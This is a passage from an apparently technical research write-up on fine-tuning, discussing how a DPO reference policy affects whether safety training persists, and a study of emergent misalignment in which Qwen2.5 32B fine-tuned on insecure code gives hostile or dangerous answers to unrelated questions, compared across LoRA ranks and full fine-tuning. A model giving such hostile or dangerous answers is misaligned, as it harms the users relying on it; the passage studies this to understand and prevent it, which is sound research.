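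where $r_S$ and $r_H$ are the rewards for safety and helpfulness. If the second stage used $\pi_0$ as its reference instead, the safety reward would drop out of the formula, and the optimum would keep nothing from the first stage.

Plaut argues that the reference cannot explain the result, because the first stage was tied to its own reference in the same way and still changed the models a lot. Plaut also argues that the reference doesn't explain why safety persisted while helpfulness did not. The first argument shows that these values of β allow large changes, but the second is less convincing because the formula gives the same policy in either training order. With β at 0.05, the two orders did end close together, at 2.24 and 2.13 for safety and 1.62 and 1.58 for helpfulness. If the safety data had the stronger effect, both orders would end near the safety-only model, and safety would appear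 to persist while helpfulness did not.

Runs of one epoch probably stop well short of the optimum, so this agreement could be a coincidence. In a short run, the starting weights may also matter more than the reference. Repeating the second stage from the safety-trained weights, with the original model as the reference, would separate their effects. This is easy with LoRA if the first adapter stays unmerged, because the original model is still available.

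### Rank and the spread of narrow training

Training can also change behaviour unrelated to the training data. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes give hostile or dangerous answers to questions that don't involve code, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on 6,000 examples of such code, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning, and then asked eight questions unrelated to code. The share of answers that were coherent and misaligned was 3.4% with a rank-32 adapter and 0.3% with full fine-tuning.

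They also measured whether training moved the model's activations towards a direction associated with misaligned answers. The cosine similarity was +0.17 at rank 1 and −0.10 with full fine-tuning, and every adapter scored higher than full fine-tuning. A second probe gave negative values for every version of the instruct model, with full fine-tuning again the lowest. These figures suggest that a low rank favours the broader change, but they measure the direction of the shift, not how often a model misbehaves at each rank.

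Drake and Eberstadt explain the difference by capacity. A general tendency to misbehave takes little capacity to learn and makes insecure code more likely, so a small adapter may rely on it, while full fine-tuning can learn the narrow habit itself. Full fine-tuning did not protect against misalignment in general, since about a fifth of the fully fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned when the training data contained openly harmful medical advice. Rank and learning rate both mattered, and the two methods used different learning rates. The adapters were also a variant that divides $\alpha$ by $\sqrt{r}$ instead of $r$, which raises their scaling factor at rank 32 from 2 to 11.3.

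These results all come from supervised fine-tuning, and DPO could behave differently. Its loss compares two answers to the same request, so much of what they share cancels out, and its gradient shrinks as the margin grows. The experiment would be easy to adapt because the researchers' control dataset contains secure answers to the same coding requests. Each insecure answer could be paired with its secure counterpart and used as the chosen response. For a fair comparison, adapters of several ranks and the full model would be trained until they all wrote insecure code equally often, then tested on the unrelated questions. Reversing the pairs would show whether a low rank also spreads good behaviour more widely.
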